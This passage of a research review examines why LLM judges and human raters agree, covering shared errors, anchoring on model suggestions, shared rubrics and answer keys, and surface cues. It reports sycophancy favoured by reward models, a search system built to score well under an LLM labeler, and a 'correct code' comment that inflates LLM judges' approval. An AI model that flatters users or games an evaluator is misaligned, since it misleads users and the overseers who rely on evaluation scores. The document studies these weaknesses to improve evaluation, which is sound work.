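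The other two statistics don't measure the probability that a pass-or-fail decision is right, though they can be mistaken for it. For the error-free verdicts, that probability was 1, but the dependability index ranged from .54 to .68 and Livingston–Lewis accuracy from .75 to .85, depending on the pass mark.

Zhu concludes that a claim about the judge requires either correct reference labels or a study that varies the judge's instructions. Varying the instructions shows only how stable the verdicts are. Reference labels worked here because Zhu had built the answers and knew what was in them. If the labels come from people who share the judge's errors, the comparison yields ac + bd again.

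### Labels that are either right or wrong

Many validation studies use yes-or-no labels, for which percent agreement is easier to analyze than a correlation. Suppose an automated judge labels 80% of answers correctly and a human labels 85% correctly. Because only two labels are possible, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on 68% of answers (.80 × .85) and both are wrong on 3% (.20 × .15), so they agree on 71%.

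If the judge's and the human's errors are related, their agreement depends on how many mistakes they share. Suppose the judge is wrong on 20% of answers and the human on 15%, and let w be the share that both get wrong. Only the judge is wrong on .20 − w of the answers, and only the human on .15 − w, so they agree on .65 + 2w. The overlap w can range from 0 to .15, where the judge also makes every error the human makes. Agreement can therefore be anywhere from 65% to 95% without any change in either one's accuracy.

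By the same reasoning, an agreement figure gives only a range for the judge's accuracy, which can differ from the human's by at most the share of answers on which the two disagree. If they agree on 90% of answers and the human is known to be 85% accurate, the judge's accuracy is between 75% and 95%.

If a judge agrees with human labels more often than those labels are correct, the two must share some errors. A perfect judge would agree with an 85%-accurate human only 85% of the time. Under conditional independence, no judge could agree more often, provided the human is right more often than not on both the correct and the incorrect answers. So agreement of 90% is possible only if the judge makes some of the human's mistakes. This check requires an estimate of human accuracy from a source other than the labels themselves, which many validation studies don't have.

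### Imperfect reference tests in medicine

Medical researchers usually check a new diagnostic test against an established one, called the reference test, which is also sometimes wrong. They describe a test by its sensitivity, the share of ill people who test positive, and its specificity, the share of healthy people who test negative. Similarly, the sensitivity of an LLM judge that looks for false claims is the share of false claims it catches.

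Vacek worked out the effect of dependent errors in 1985. As Dendukuri and Joseph (2001), in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, restate the result, the probability that two tests are both positive for an ill person is

$$P(\text{both positive} \mid \text{ill}) = S_1 S_2 + \text{cov}$$

where $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the sensitivities and cov is the covariance of the two results among ill people. It is zero when the tests are conditionally independent and positive when they tend to detect or miss the same patients. The probability that both are negative rises by the same amount, so total agreement among ill people rises by twice the covariance. Dendukuri and Joseph also give its limits. For sensitivities of .80 and .85 the covariance must lie between −.03 and .12, and these limits produce the 65% and 95% from the example above.

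Dendukuri and Joseph illustrate the problem of having only two measures with 162 Cambodian refugees in Canada who were tested for a parasitic worm. A blood test was positive for 125 people and a stool examination for 40, with 38 positive on both. If the stool examination was perfect, about 25% of the refugees were infected. If the blood test was perfect, about 77% were. The results fit both possibilities equally well because they contain only three independent numbers, and there are at least five unknowns (two sensitivities, two specificities and the infection rate). They therefore had to use outside knowledge about the tests, and they warn that the choice of assumptions would affect the answer even with an infinite sample.

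When a new test's errors are conditionally independent of those of an imperfect reference, comparing the two generally makes the new test look worse than it is. If the errors are positively correlated, the new test can look better than it is. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which the reference detects half of all typhoid cases and never gives a false positive, while the new test detects 80% of cases. If their results correlate at .4 among the ill, the new test appears to detect 96%. Out of 100 patients with typhoid, it finds 48 of the 50 that the reference found, but only 32 of the 50 that the reference missed. An LLM judge with the same error pattern would catch nearly every false claim that human raters had noticed, but overlook more than a third of those they hadn't.

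Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, shows how to calculate the full range of possible accuracy without assuming anything about how errors overlap. One example is a rapid COVID-19 antigen test that its manufacturer had compared with a PCR test. The antigen test missed 15.4% of people who tested positive by PCR. Obradović assumed that PCR detects 90% of infections and gives no false positives. Out of 100 infected people, PCR would then find 90, and the antigen test would find about 76 of those. The antigen test could have found at most four of the other ten, because few people tested positive on it alone. Its true rate of missed infections was therefore between 20% and 23.9%, well above the reported 15.4%.

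Researchers can narrow such a range if they have reason to think two tests fail together. Obradović formalizes this as a "tendency to wrongly agree", meaning that when the reference is wrong about a patient, the new test is more likely than not to make the same error. The assumption is plausible when both tests use the same kind of sample, such as a nasal swab, and similarly plausible when a human rater and an LLM judge read the same text. Standard corrections for an imperfect reference do not account for this tendency. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* compared several of these corrections, and all performed poorly in simulations where the two tests' errors were dependent.

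A shared influence has to be strong to matter much. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) simulated an unmeasured characteristic that affects two tests and found that ignoring it usually caused little bias, even when its effects were moderate, because the covariance depends on the product of the two effects. Suppose half of all incorrect answers are fluent, and fluency raises the judge's chance of wrongly approving one from 20% to 40% and the human's from 10% to 30%. The covariance is .5 × .5 × .2 × .2 = .01, which adds only two percentage points to their agreement on incorrect answers. If fluency raised both chances from 10% to 90%, it would add 32 points. One moderate bias is therefore unlikely to explain a high agreement figure, although several could add up, and a fact missing from the text can affect everyone who reads it.

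### The lens model

So far S has stood for everything that the judge and the human share apart from the target. Psychologists who study judgment can break it into parts with the lens model, in which a person estimates something unobservable from visible cues, each an imperfect sign of it. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) traces the model to the psychologists Fritz Heider and Egon Brunswik. In an early application in 1955, ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from their responses to inkblots. The median correlation between the estimates and the patients' scores on an IQ test was .47.

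To analyze such a correlation, researchers fit two linear formulas to the same cues, one that predicts the outcome and one that predicts the person's judgment. The lens-model equation, in the notation of Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026), in *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained*, is

$$r_a = R_e R_i\,G + \sqrt{1-R_e^2}\;\sqrt{1-R_i^2}\;C$$

$r_a$ is the correlation between judgment and outcome. $R_e$ measures how well the cues predict the outcome, and $R_i$ measures how well they predict the judgment. $G$ is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, so it is high when the person weights the cues in the way that best predicts the outcome. $C$ is the correlation between the two formulas' errors.

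A validation study can use the same equation with the human label in place of the outcome. Suppose measured cues such as length, formatting and number of sources predict the LLM judge's scores with a correlation of .8 and the human labels with a correlation of .7. If G is .9 and C is .3, the agreement is .63, of which .50 comes from the measured cues and .13 from everything else. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compares language models and organizations in this way to find out whether they give the same cues the same weight.

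A high G in such a study means that the judge and the raters weight cues similarly. It would be just as high if the cues predicted nothing, so checking their value requires data on outcomes. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) includes a study in which three pathologists rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease from 193 biopsy slides. The correlation between their ratings and how long the patients lived was −.001. An evaluator trained to reproduce those ratings could agree closely with the pathologists and still fail to predict survival.

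C also changes meaning when the criterion is another person's judgment. Psychologists usually interpret it as knowledge that a linear formula fails to capture, but here it can equally reflect a shared mistake. C averaged only about .08 in earlier lens-model studies, and it is likely to be larger in studies of AI outputs because a text has many features and researchers usually measure only a few.

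### Why experts agree

A judge and a human can agree even if they rely on entirely different cues. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, modeled each expert's opinion as a weighted average of cues plus random noise. If all the cues correlate with one another at $\rho_c$ and the two experts are equally noisy and equally selective among cues, the correlation between their opinions can be written as

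$$\frac{\rho_c + (1-\rho_c)\sum w_i w'_i}{\left[\rho_c + (1-\rho_c)\sum w_i^2\right](1+\delta)}$$

where $w_i$ and $w'_i$ are the weights that the two experts give to cue i, and δ is the ratio of noise to signal in their opinions. Suppose that an LLM judge scores answers only by their length, a human rater scores them only by how many examples they contain, and neither makes random errors. The sum of $w_i w'_i$ is then zero, the sum of $w_i^2$ is 1 and δ is zero, so the formula reduces to $\rho_c$. If longer answers tend to have more examples and the two features correlate at .6, the judge and the human agree at .6 without having used a single cue in common.

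Over most of the range they examined, Broomell and Budescu found that the correlation among cues affected agreement more than the similarity of the experts' weights did. They tested the model on 16 fantasy-baseball players who estimated the value of professional players from statistics:

| Number of statistics | Correlation among them | Predicted agreement | Observed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
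| 4 | .74 | .92 | .88 |
| 4 | .49 | .85 | .77 |
| 5 | .61 | .72 | .66 |
| 5 | .27 | .60 | .61 |

The predictions were close, though each row is based on only a few people. Correlated cues explained only part of the agreement, because participants whose statistics correlated at .49 agreed more than those whose statistics correlated at .61. The model could account for this because it also used estimates of each person's weights and noise.

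Broomell and Budescu also asked whether experts might agree simply because they are all accurate. They showed that if two experts each correlate with the truth at $v$, their correlation with each other must be at least $2v^2 - 1$. For $v = .7$ this minimum is −.02, so two fairly accurate experts need not agree at all. If they have nothing in common except the truth, they correlate at $v^2$, or .49. Yet studies that Broomell and Budescu cite found correlations between experts of .76 to .79 in medicine and .82 to .96 in economic modeling. Unless those experts were extremely accurate, much of their agreement must have come from relying on the same or related information.

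### Shared cues can be valid

Relying on the same information is often reasonable. If two weather forecasters both consult a barometer, they agree partly because they use the same instrument, but air pressure does help predict rain. Similarly, a judge and a human may both prefer programming answers that include a worked example because such answers are correct more often. S is defined as uncorrelated with T, so most real cues are a mixture of the two.

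The model divides the agreement that such a cue produces into a part due to correctness and a part due to the cue's errors. Suppose the judge's score and the human label both correlate at .8 with the presence of a worked example and have nothing else in common. They then correlate with each other at .8 × .8 = .64. If the cue correlates with correctness at .6, the judge's true validity is .8 × .6 = .48, and so is the human's. Correctness therefore accounts for .48 × .48 = .23 of the agreement. The other .41 comes from answers for which the cue is misleading, such as incorrect ones with a worked example. In general, the valid share of the agreement is the square of the cue's correlation with the target, which is 36% here and would be 90% for a cue that correlated with correctness at .95.

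Competent and unbiased raters will therefore share errors whenever they rely on the same incomplete evidence. Statistically removing a shared cue is also not a safe correction, because it removes valid agreement along with spurious agreement. To find out how much of the agreement is spurious, a researcher has to know how well the cue predicts the target quality in the outputs under study, and this can change from one set of outputs to another. If developers train a model to add a worked example to every answer, correct or not, the examples no longer help raters recognize correct answers.

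## Raters who see the machine's output, or share its rubric and answer key

The calculations so far assume that the rater and the evaluator work separately, even if they read the same answer and respond to the same cues. Many labeling projects do not keep them separate. Raters may see the evaluator's verdict before giving their own, follow the rubric in the evaluator's prompt, or grade against the same answer key. Some evaluators were also trained on the labels later used to test them. Each of these links can raise agreement without making the evaluator more accurate, but researchers can remove or measure most of them by changing how they collect labels.

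### Labels that start from a model's draft

Labeling is slow, so many teams have a language model propose labels that people accept or correct. If researchers then test the same model against those labels, its own suggestions directly contaminate the test.

Suppose a judge is right about 60% of answers and an unaided rater about 85%, with unrelated errors. Both are right on 51% of answers and both are wrong on 6%, so they agree on 57%. Now suppose the rater sees the judge's verdicts and copies them on half of the answers. Agreement rises to 78.5%, because the two match on all of the copied half and on 57% of the rest. The judge is no more accurate than before, and the rater's accuracy has dropped from 85% to 72.5%. In general, if raters copy a share p of the verdicts and would otherwise agree on a share a, the observed agreement is p + (1 − p)a.

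In hiring, supervisors' knowledge of assessment results made little measurable difference, but seeing a machine's output can have a large effect on people who label text. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment that measured this effect with 410 crowdworkers. In the main part, workers read 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, and marked which of 20 themes each quote contained. Five people labeled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. One group worked unaided, while other groups saw themes suggested by GPT-4 as a plain list, a list that disclosed its AI origin, or highlighted options in the form.

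Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only when people chose most of the model's labels and the model chose most of theirs. GPT-4's average F1 was .47 against labels from people working unaided and .79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as a plain list. GPT-4's own labels were the same in both comparisons, so the whole improvement came from the change in the human labels. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from .44 to .79 in the same test with its own suggestions.

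Using several raters did not keep the suggestions from influencing the labels. A majority of raters chose 40% of GPT-4's suggested labels when working unaided, and 81 to 87%, depending on the format, when they had seen the suggestions. The share chosen by all five raters rose from 8% to 28 to 38%. Because the suggestions also made raters agree more with one another, comparing GPT-4's agreement with raters to the raters' agreement with one another would not have exposed the problem. Telling raters that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent the influence either.

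The workers didn't seem to be rushing, either. They spent longer on each quote than the unaided group, partly because they had an extra question to answer, and failed comprehension checks about as often. Schroeder and colleagues caution that crowdworkers may be unusually easy to influence, but *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) found a similar change among expert annotators. On average, the experts' labels were 43.9% similar to an LLM's when they worked unaided and 71.5% similar when they saw its suggestions.

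Neither experiment had a set of labels known to be correct, so they can't show whether the suggestions misled people or helped them notice themes they had missed. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that both can happen. Assessors from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) judged whether a cited passage supported a sentence in an AI-written answer fully, partially or not at all. They matched GPT-4o's label 56% of the time on 22 topics they judged without seeing it, and 72% of the time on 14 other topics where they saw it first.

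Chance agreement, calculated from the label totals, was about the same in both conditions, so kappa rose from roughly .33 to .57. By the formula above, copying GPT-4o's label on a little over a third of the pairs would account for the increase. But the topics differed between conditions, and some may have been easier to agree on.

Thakur and colleagues then had another person judge 537 of the disagreements from scratch:

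| How the NIST assessor had worked | New judge matched GPT-4o | New judge matched the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 51% | 31% |
| After seeing GPT-4o's label | 52% | 37% |

If the new judge was usually right, GPT-4o was correct in many of the cases where an assessor had disagreed with it. Thakur and colleagues found that assessors sometimes missed a supporting statement in the middle or at the end of a passage, a mistake that a suggested label could help them catch. But GPT-4o also made errors, such as giving partial support to passages that shared only a theme with the sentence, and assessors who saw its suggestions could have repeated them. The new judge read the same text as GPT-4o and may have made some of the same errors. A second language model, Llama 3.1 405B, agreed with GPT-4o even more strongly, which may mean only that the two models label similarly.

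Assisted labels can therefore be better and still be a poor test of the model that suggested them. Using a different model to draft the labels only partly solves this. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, Llama's labels had an F1 of .62 against GPT-4's, higher than either model's score against unaided people, so labels drafted by one would probably favor the other. It is safer to withhold the suggestions on a random sample of items and validate the evaluator only on that sample. Comparing agreement on that sample with agreement on the remaining items also shows how much the suggestions raised it.

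People affect one another's ratings in a similar way. For *SummEval*, Fabbri and colleagues (2021) had three experts rate the news summaries that Narayanan later used to compare a judge's agreement with different groups of raters. After the first round, the experts' agreement was .41 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. The experts then reviewed the ratings on which they had differed widely, while seeing one another's scores, and alpha rose to .71. Some of this increase probably came from correcting mistakes, and some from moving toward the majority. The revised ratings may well be a better criterion, and no automated judge influenced them. But .71 does not estimate how well experts agree when they work alone, so it is the wrong baseline for a judge that worked alone.

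### The dispute over relevance judgments

Researchers in information retrieval have debated a related circularity since LLMs began to label search results. To compare search engines, they need to know which documents are relevant to each query. TREC, NIST's long-running series of search evaluations, has traditionally paid people to judge this. In *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023) warned that if an LLM supplies these judgments and a search engine uses a similar LLM to rank documents, the evaluation partly compares a model with itself.

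They also considered why this might not matter. The labeling model might be too expensive for a search engine to run, or it might have information the search engine lacks. They noted that the first reason fails if the search engine uses the model only to reorder a handful of documents.

According to Thomas and colleagues, Clarke and Dietz knew that the organizers of TREC in 2024 were using UMBRELA, an LLM-based labeling tool, and entered a system that reordered its results according to UMBRELA's output, so it scored well under UMBRELA's labels. In *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024), Clarke and Dietz argued that the TREC data did not support the conclusion that LLMs can replace human assessors.

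Soboroff made a more general argument in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024). As Thomas and colleagues summarize it, an evaluation has to be a better guide to what users want than the system it measures. Otherwise, a search engine that surpasses the evaluator will lose points wherever it is right and the evaluator is wrong.

Thomas and colleagues accept this requirement but think banning LLM labels would not solve the problem, because human assessors also make mistakes and set a ceiling. They point out that a difference between LLM and human labels does not show which is wrong. To find out, researchers can compare both with labels from the person who needed the information, or from someone equally qualified. They cite an earlier study in which an LLM agreed with such labels more often than third-party human judges did.

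That test answers the objection that human labels are automatically better, but not Clarke and Dietz's demonstration, because a labeling tool can be accurate on ordinary search results and still overrate a system built to score well with it. The test also depends on blind labeling. If the person with the original question only corrects an LLM's draft, the comparison again favors the LLM.

### One rubric for the judge and the raters

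A rubric specifies which features of an answer count and how much. In the lens model, giving the judge and the raters the same rubric should raise G, the similarity of the weights they place on cues. If the rubric rewards structure and completeness but omits correctness, both will tend to overlook false claims in well-organized answers. But a shared rubric can also properly remove disagreement about what is being judged. Without a common definition, one person may take "helpful" to mean accurate and another may take it to mean friendly, and they would then disagree even if both judged perfectly.

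Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, tested how much agreement depends on a common rubric. Their three judges, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, scored the responses of 32 models to 100 writing tasks. Song and colleagues measured how well the judges agreed with one another and collected no human labels. For two of the 32 models, they also varied how the judges obtained their rubrics:

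| Rubric | Responses by DeepSeek-R1 | Responses by Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary checklist, the same for all judges | .64 | .67 |
| Each judge writes its own | .22 | .25 |
| Same five dimension names, but each judge writes its own criteria | .54 | .70 |
| One judge writes the full rubric for all | .61 | .65 |

The figures are average correlations between judges, except that the last row covers only Gemini and GPT. With separate rubrics, the average across the two models was about .24. Giving the judges only five common headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) raised it to .62. The paper's headline claim that rubric structure accounts for 62% of agreement appears to come from dividing the increase from .24 to .62 by .62. The common headings recovered about nine-tenths of the agreement lost by replacing the ordinary checklist with separate rubrics.

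Song and colleagues interpret the lost agreement as an illusion. They think judges with a common checklist converge on surface features, such as formatting and confident tone, and start to disagree when they have to evaluate substance. Each judge had to list relevant knowledge about the subject and its own possible biases before writing its own rubric.

One of their cases fits this account well. A model wrote an investment pitch for a company offering for-profit school tutoring in China, without addressing a 2021 policy that had banned the business. With the ordinary checklist, Claude and Gemini both scored the pitch above 9 out of 10. After the judges listed what they knew about the subject, GPT gave it 3.7 and Claude 6.5, both citing the regulatory problem, while Gemini still gave it 9.9. Claude and Gemini's earlier agreement was a shared error. But the example comes from the cases with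 the largest disagreements, so it can't be used to estimate how common such errors are.

A simpler possible explanation for the fall in agreement is that judges with different rubrics are measuring different things. For a Gothic horror story, one judge might score atmosphere and another psychological ambiguity. Both scores could be accurate and still correlate weakly. Song and colleagues describe the separate rubrics as valid, so it is hard to treat disagreement between them as proof that the earlier agreement was false.

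Separate rubrics could also add noise. Song and colleagues reject this explanation because they argue that noise would have lowered agreement everywhere, while their procedure raised it by .22 on education tasks and .27 on academic tasks and lowered it by .06 on literature. But each domain contained only 12 to 19 tasks, and these figures are hard to reconcile with the average drop of .18 at the same setting, since they report that the changes for finance and politics fell between +.27 and −.06. Pooling different kinds of tasks can change a correlation, but they do not explain how such small declines in the separate domains produced a much larger one overall.

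The experiment therefore shows that shared headings greatly increase agreement between judges, but not that the extra agreement is spurious. Song and colleagues acknowledge that without human labels they cannot say which method is more accurate. To decide between the explanations, researchers would need responses with known faults, to see whether judges find more of them with separate rubrics.

In the same study, the judges agreed much more about models than about individual responses. When Song and colleagues averaged each model's scores over the 100 tasks, the judges' rankings of the 32 models correlated at .99. For individual responses, the average correlation was .72. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the .72 also averages over settings that made the judges' output more random. With randomness at its minimum, the scores for individual responses correlated at about .78.

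Averaging explains much of the remaining gap. Random errors largely cancel out over 100 tasks, and the models were easy to tell apart, with average scores ranging from 1.2 to 7.8 out of 10. A ranking correlation of .99 is therefore compatible with many errors on individual responses and with a bias shared by all the judges. If all three overrate confident prose and some models write more confidently than others, the judges will agree almost perfectly on a distorted ranking. Training a model on the scores depends on individual judgments, so the lower figure is the relevant one for that use.

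Evidence about human raters and LLM judges that share a rubric is more limited. For *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), a benchmark of how AI models behave under pressure, 50 people rated 50 conversations on the same five-point scale as the LLM judge, with five raters per conversation. Their average scores correlated with the judge's at .84. The raters and the judge also selected which of the rubric's specific criteria each conversation met. Compared with the raters' majority choices, the judge's selections had an F1 of .69 on criteria for good behavior but only .11 on criteria for bad behavior.

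The judge and the raters often reached similar scores while disagreeing about what had gone wrong. The common scale may have led them to similar scores. But F1 can be very low when either the judge or the raters rarely select a criterion, and Petrova and Burden suggest that unclear criteria or the design of the form may have contributed.

A direct test of the rubric's effect would give all raters the same short definition of the target. Half would also get the judge's rubric, while the other half would write their own or give an overall judgment. If the second group agreed with the judge much less, the shared rubric would explain part of the first group's agreement. Researchers would still need some check on quality to tell whether the rubric had clarified the target or narrowed it.

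### One answer key

Many automated judges grade an answer by comparing it with a reference answer, and human raters often receive the same reference. If the reference is wrong, both will reject a correct answer that differs from it. Suppose an answer key is wrong on 10 of 100 questions and an AI system gets those 10 right. A rater and a judge that both follow the key will agree on all 100 answers and be wrong about 10 of them. A weaker system that repeats the key's mistakes can get a higher score.

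References are still worth using. In *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick and colleagues had finance professionals write 160 questions with reference answers and then grade AI responses for correctness. Without a correct reference, LLM judges agreed closely with the experts only on questions they could answer themselves. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with the experts better when given human-written references than the much stronger GPT-4o did when given model-written ones.

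That result shows how much judges depend on their references. But some of the improvement could come from shared error, because the experts who graded the responses came from the group that wrote the references. If an expert misunderstood a tax rule, the mistake could appear in both the reference and the grading, and a judge that followed the reference would seem to be right.

Researchers can measure this effect by having other experts grade a sample of answers without the key, using textbooks or original documents. Any disagreement with the key's verdict is a reason to recheck the key. This check should catch individual errors in the key, but it would miss mistakes that are common in the profession.

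### Evaluators trained on the labels

An evaluator can also learn the raters' errors before the study begins. Developers test reward models on preference pairs held out of training. This prevents a model from relying on memorized answers, but the model can still share the raters' biases.

Leakage is harder to rule out for LLM judges, because researchers outside the company that built a model seldom know what it was trained on. Public benchmarks often include the human labels. If a judge has memorized some of those labels, its agreement with them is inflated, just as it is when a rater copies the judge. A judge that has memorized 30% of the labels and agrees with people on 70% of the rest will agree with them 79% of the time overall.

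Thomas and colleagues argue that a judge's memorization of labels doesn't necessarily undermine validity if the labels are correct, though it may hide how poorly the judge handles new material. This argument applies to labels from people who really needed the answer, or labels that researchers constructed to be correct. If the labels are careless approvals, a judge that has memorized them repeats the raters' mistakes.

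How often this happens is unclear. MT-Bench's human labels have been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on them. But the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested in 2026 agreed with those labels no more often than GPT-4 had in the original study by Zheng and colleagues. Extensive memorization would probably have produced higher agreement.

New items are the most reliable protection against leakage. For the TREC evaluation described above, the organizers drew questions from recent search logs around July 2024, shortly before teams submitted their systems. Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o had probably seen many of the web passages in training, but the assessors' labels did not yet exist. If researchers have both an old public set and a new private set of similar difficulty, lower agreement on the new set suggests leakage.

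A milder version of the problem occurs when developers try many prompts and keep the one that agrees best with the human labels. That prompt may partly fit quirks of those labels, so the developers need a second set of labels, not used for tuning, to estimate its agreement.

### Blind labeling

A study that guards against all of these links might proceed as follows:

1. Researchers write a short definition of the target quality before they write the judge's prompt, and give the raters that definition.
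2. They choose new items and keep some of the labels out of any training or prompt tuning.
3. Raters who did not help to build the judge label each item alone, without seeing the judge's scores or explanations, the name of the system that produced the answer or one another's labels.
4. The judge scores the same items without access to the human labels or the name of the system.
5. A random part of the raters works without the judge's rubric, and another part without the answer key.
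6. Researchers save the original labels before any discussion and report agreement with those labels as well as with any revised ones.

Few studies do all of this, but some do much of it. *Edit Recommendation* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict a user's next request for an edit, had a person label 100 predictions, 50 that its LLM judge had accepted and 50 that it had rejected, without seeing which were which. The judge had checked each prediction against a list of requirements, while the annotator answered the simpler question of whether sending the predicted request would get the same edit as the user's real one. The annotator and the judge agreed on 93 of the 100 predictions, with a kappa of .86.

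Neither copying nor an identical rubric explains that agreement. The human rater and the automated evaluator both compared the prediction with the user's real request, but that request is a record of what the user asked for, so it is unlikely to be wrong in the way an answer key can be. The main weakness is that only one person did the checking.

Hiding information from an LLM judge can matter as much as hiding it from human raters. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (Ravideshik and Kejriwal, 2026), LLM judges rated whether a system had correctly decided that two database entries referred to the same thing. Reversing the decision shown to the judges, while leaving the evidence unchanged, moved scores by more than two points out of ten in 53 to 99% of pairs.

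A good judge should change its score when a right decision becomes a wrong one, so these shifts alone don't show bias. Their direction is more informative, because a judge that goes by the evidence should move toward the displayed decision in at most about half of the pairs. In most conditions the judges stayed near or below that level. But on one dataset with nearly identical names, when the prompt gave little guidance, all three judges moved toward the displayed decision in 70 to 80% of pairs from one system.

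Ravideshik and Kejriwal also rated 102 pairs themselves, without seeing each other's scores. They used the same prompts as the judges, including those that showed the system's decision. They knew the correct answers independently, so they could check their own accuracy. Their averaged ratings were right for all 50 matching pairs but for only 83% of the 52 that did not match, and a judge that reproduced those ratings perfectly would have made the same mistakes.

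*Tiny Moves* (Dobrowolska, Hintzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that human raters can share much of an LLM judge's information even when they can't see its verdicts. The study tested AI systems that repair descriptions of biological pathways, which are sequences of chemical reactions in a cell. The team planted errors in correct descriptions, and an LLM judge decided whether each error remained after the repair. Two expert biologists labeled 20 of the results without seeing the judge's verdicts or each other's labels. But they worked from the exact prompt the judge had received, along with the correct and corrupted versions of each statement.

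Krippendorff's alpha between the judge and the experts was 1.00 for one expert and .90 for the other, the latter reflecting a single disagreement on 20 items. The blinding rules out copying, and the answer key was probably sound because the correct statements came from a curated database. But the prompt asked only whether the planted error was still present. If a system removed that error and introduced another elsewhere, the experts and the judge could all correctly record a success despite the new error. The high agreement therefore supports the judge's ability to answer only this narrow question, and the study used a separate measure to check whether the rest of the pathway remained intact.

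However, giving the judge and the experts the same instructions did not guarantee agreement. In a second task, the judge and two experts again followed identical instructions, this time to check whether AI-written descriptions contained 27 known reactions. Alpha between the judge and each expert ranged from .35 to .70 across four criteria. On whether a description named the right starting molecules, alpha was .93 between the two experts but only .41 and .49 between the judge and each expert.

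Dobrowolska and colleagues reviewed the disagreements and found that the judge and the experts differed in how literally they read a description. The prompt required specific references to molecules, including the complex they belong to. The experts were stricter than the judge about molecules that join only briefly, and wanted the description to name them as a unit. But they accepted one member of a protein family as standing for the whole family, and the judge did not. The prompt did not mention this exception, so the experts probably brought it from their training. Hiding the judge's verdicts cannot remove a convention that raters already share. If a judge had learned the same convention, it would have agreed with them more often, whether or not the convention was right.

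## Surface features that sway people and evaluators alike

Blind labeling stops raters from copying an evaluator, but both can still respond to the same cues, such as length, formatting, confident tone, apparent authority or agreement with the user. A study that tested only people or only evaluators can't show how much a cue increases agreement between them, so the most useful evidence comes from experiments in which both judged the same answers.

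### Confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether confident writing hides factual errors from people. They used hidden instructions to make language models answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and asked crowdworkers to mark the errors in each answer. The instructions might also have changed how many errors the answers contained, so the researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves for each type of error.

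Crowdworkers underestimated the rate of factual errors, more so when answers were assertive and less so when they were cautious. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers' own check found the opposite. The checkers knew what the study was about, so they were not fully impartial.

Another group's ratings of overall quality correlated at .68 with how assertive the answers seemed. This is weaker evidence of bias, because better answers may also sound more assertive.

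Hosking and colleagues did not test an automated evaluator, but Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) did something comparable with LLM judges of computer programs in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*. They added the comment "correct code" to the top of programs they knew to be correct or incorrect. In Python, GPT-4o's approval rate rose from 84.7% to 92.2% for correct programs and from 36.9% to 49.0% for incorrect ones. Its accuracy changed little, from 73.9% to 71.6%, because the comment raised approval of both.

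Moon and colleagues tested no people. A human rater who trusted the same comment would approve many of the same faulty programs, but experienced programmers might well ignore it. The two studies therefore make it plausible that confidence sways both people and AI judges, but they don't measure how much of this weakness the two share.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested people and a reward model on the same pairs of responses. They collected 266 misconceptions and generated two responses to each, one that convincingly agreed with the user's mistaken belief and one that corrected it and explained why.

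The reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 usually scored the correction higher than the sycophantic response. But for the hardest misconceptions, those Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, it scored the sycophantic response higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also usually preferred the correction, but were less reliable on harder misconceptions. People and the reward model therefore tended to make errors on the same kinds of item.

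Flattery may not be the main reason for this overlap. The crowdworkers did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, and they had no internet access, so some may not have known which response was true. Sharma and colleagues also selected each sycophantic response from 4,096 candidates using a related reward model, which probably made it unusually persuasive.

They also analyzed 15,000 ordinary preference pairs and found that matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which response people chose. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

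Newer evidence shows that much of the human preference for agreement is appropriate. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated cases in which the user was right from cases in which the user was wrong. They subtracted the share of pairs in which the preferred response was less agreeable from the share in which it was more agreeable. Some of the resulting gaps, in percentage points, were:

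| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Preferring agreement is reasonable in the second row and probably an error in the third. The three datasets differ most in the third row, so the contaminant depends heavily on who the raters are. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of an open website, HH-RLHF used crowdworkers playing the role of a user, and Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. An LLM grader judged both the claims and the responses. It matched human labels about 92% of the time, but most of those labels came from people who had discussed their disagreements before settling on a label.

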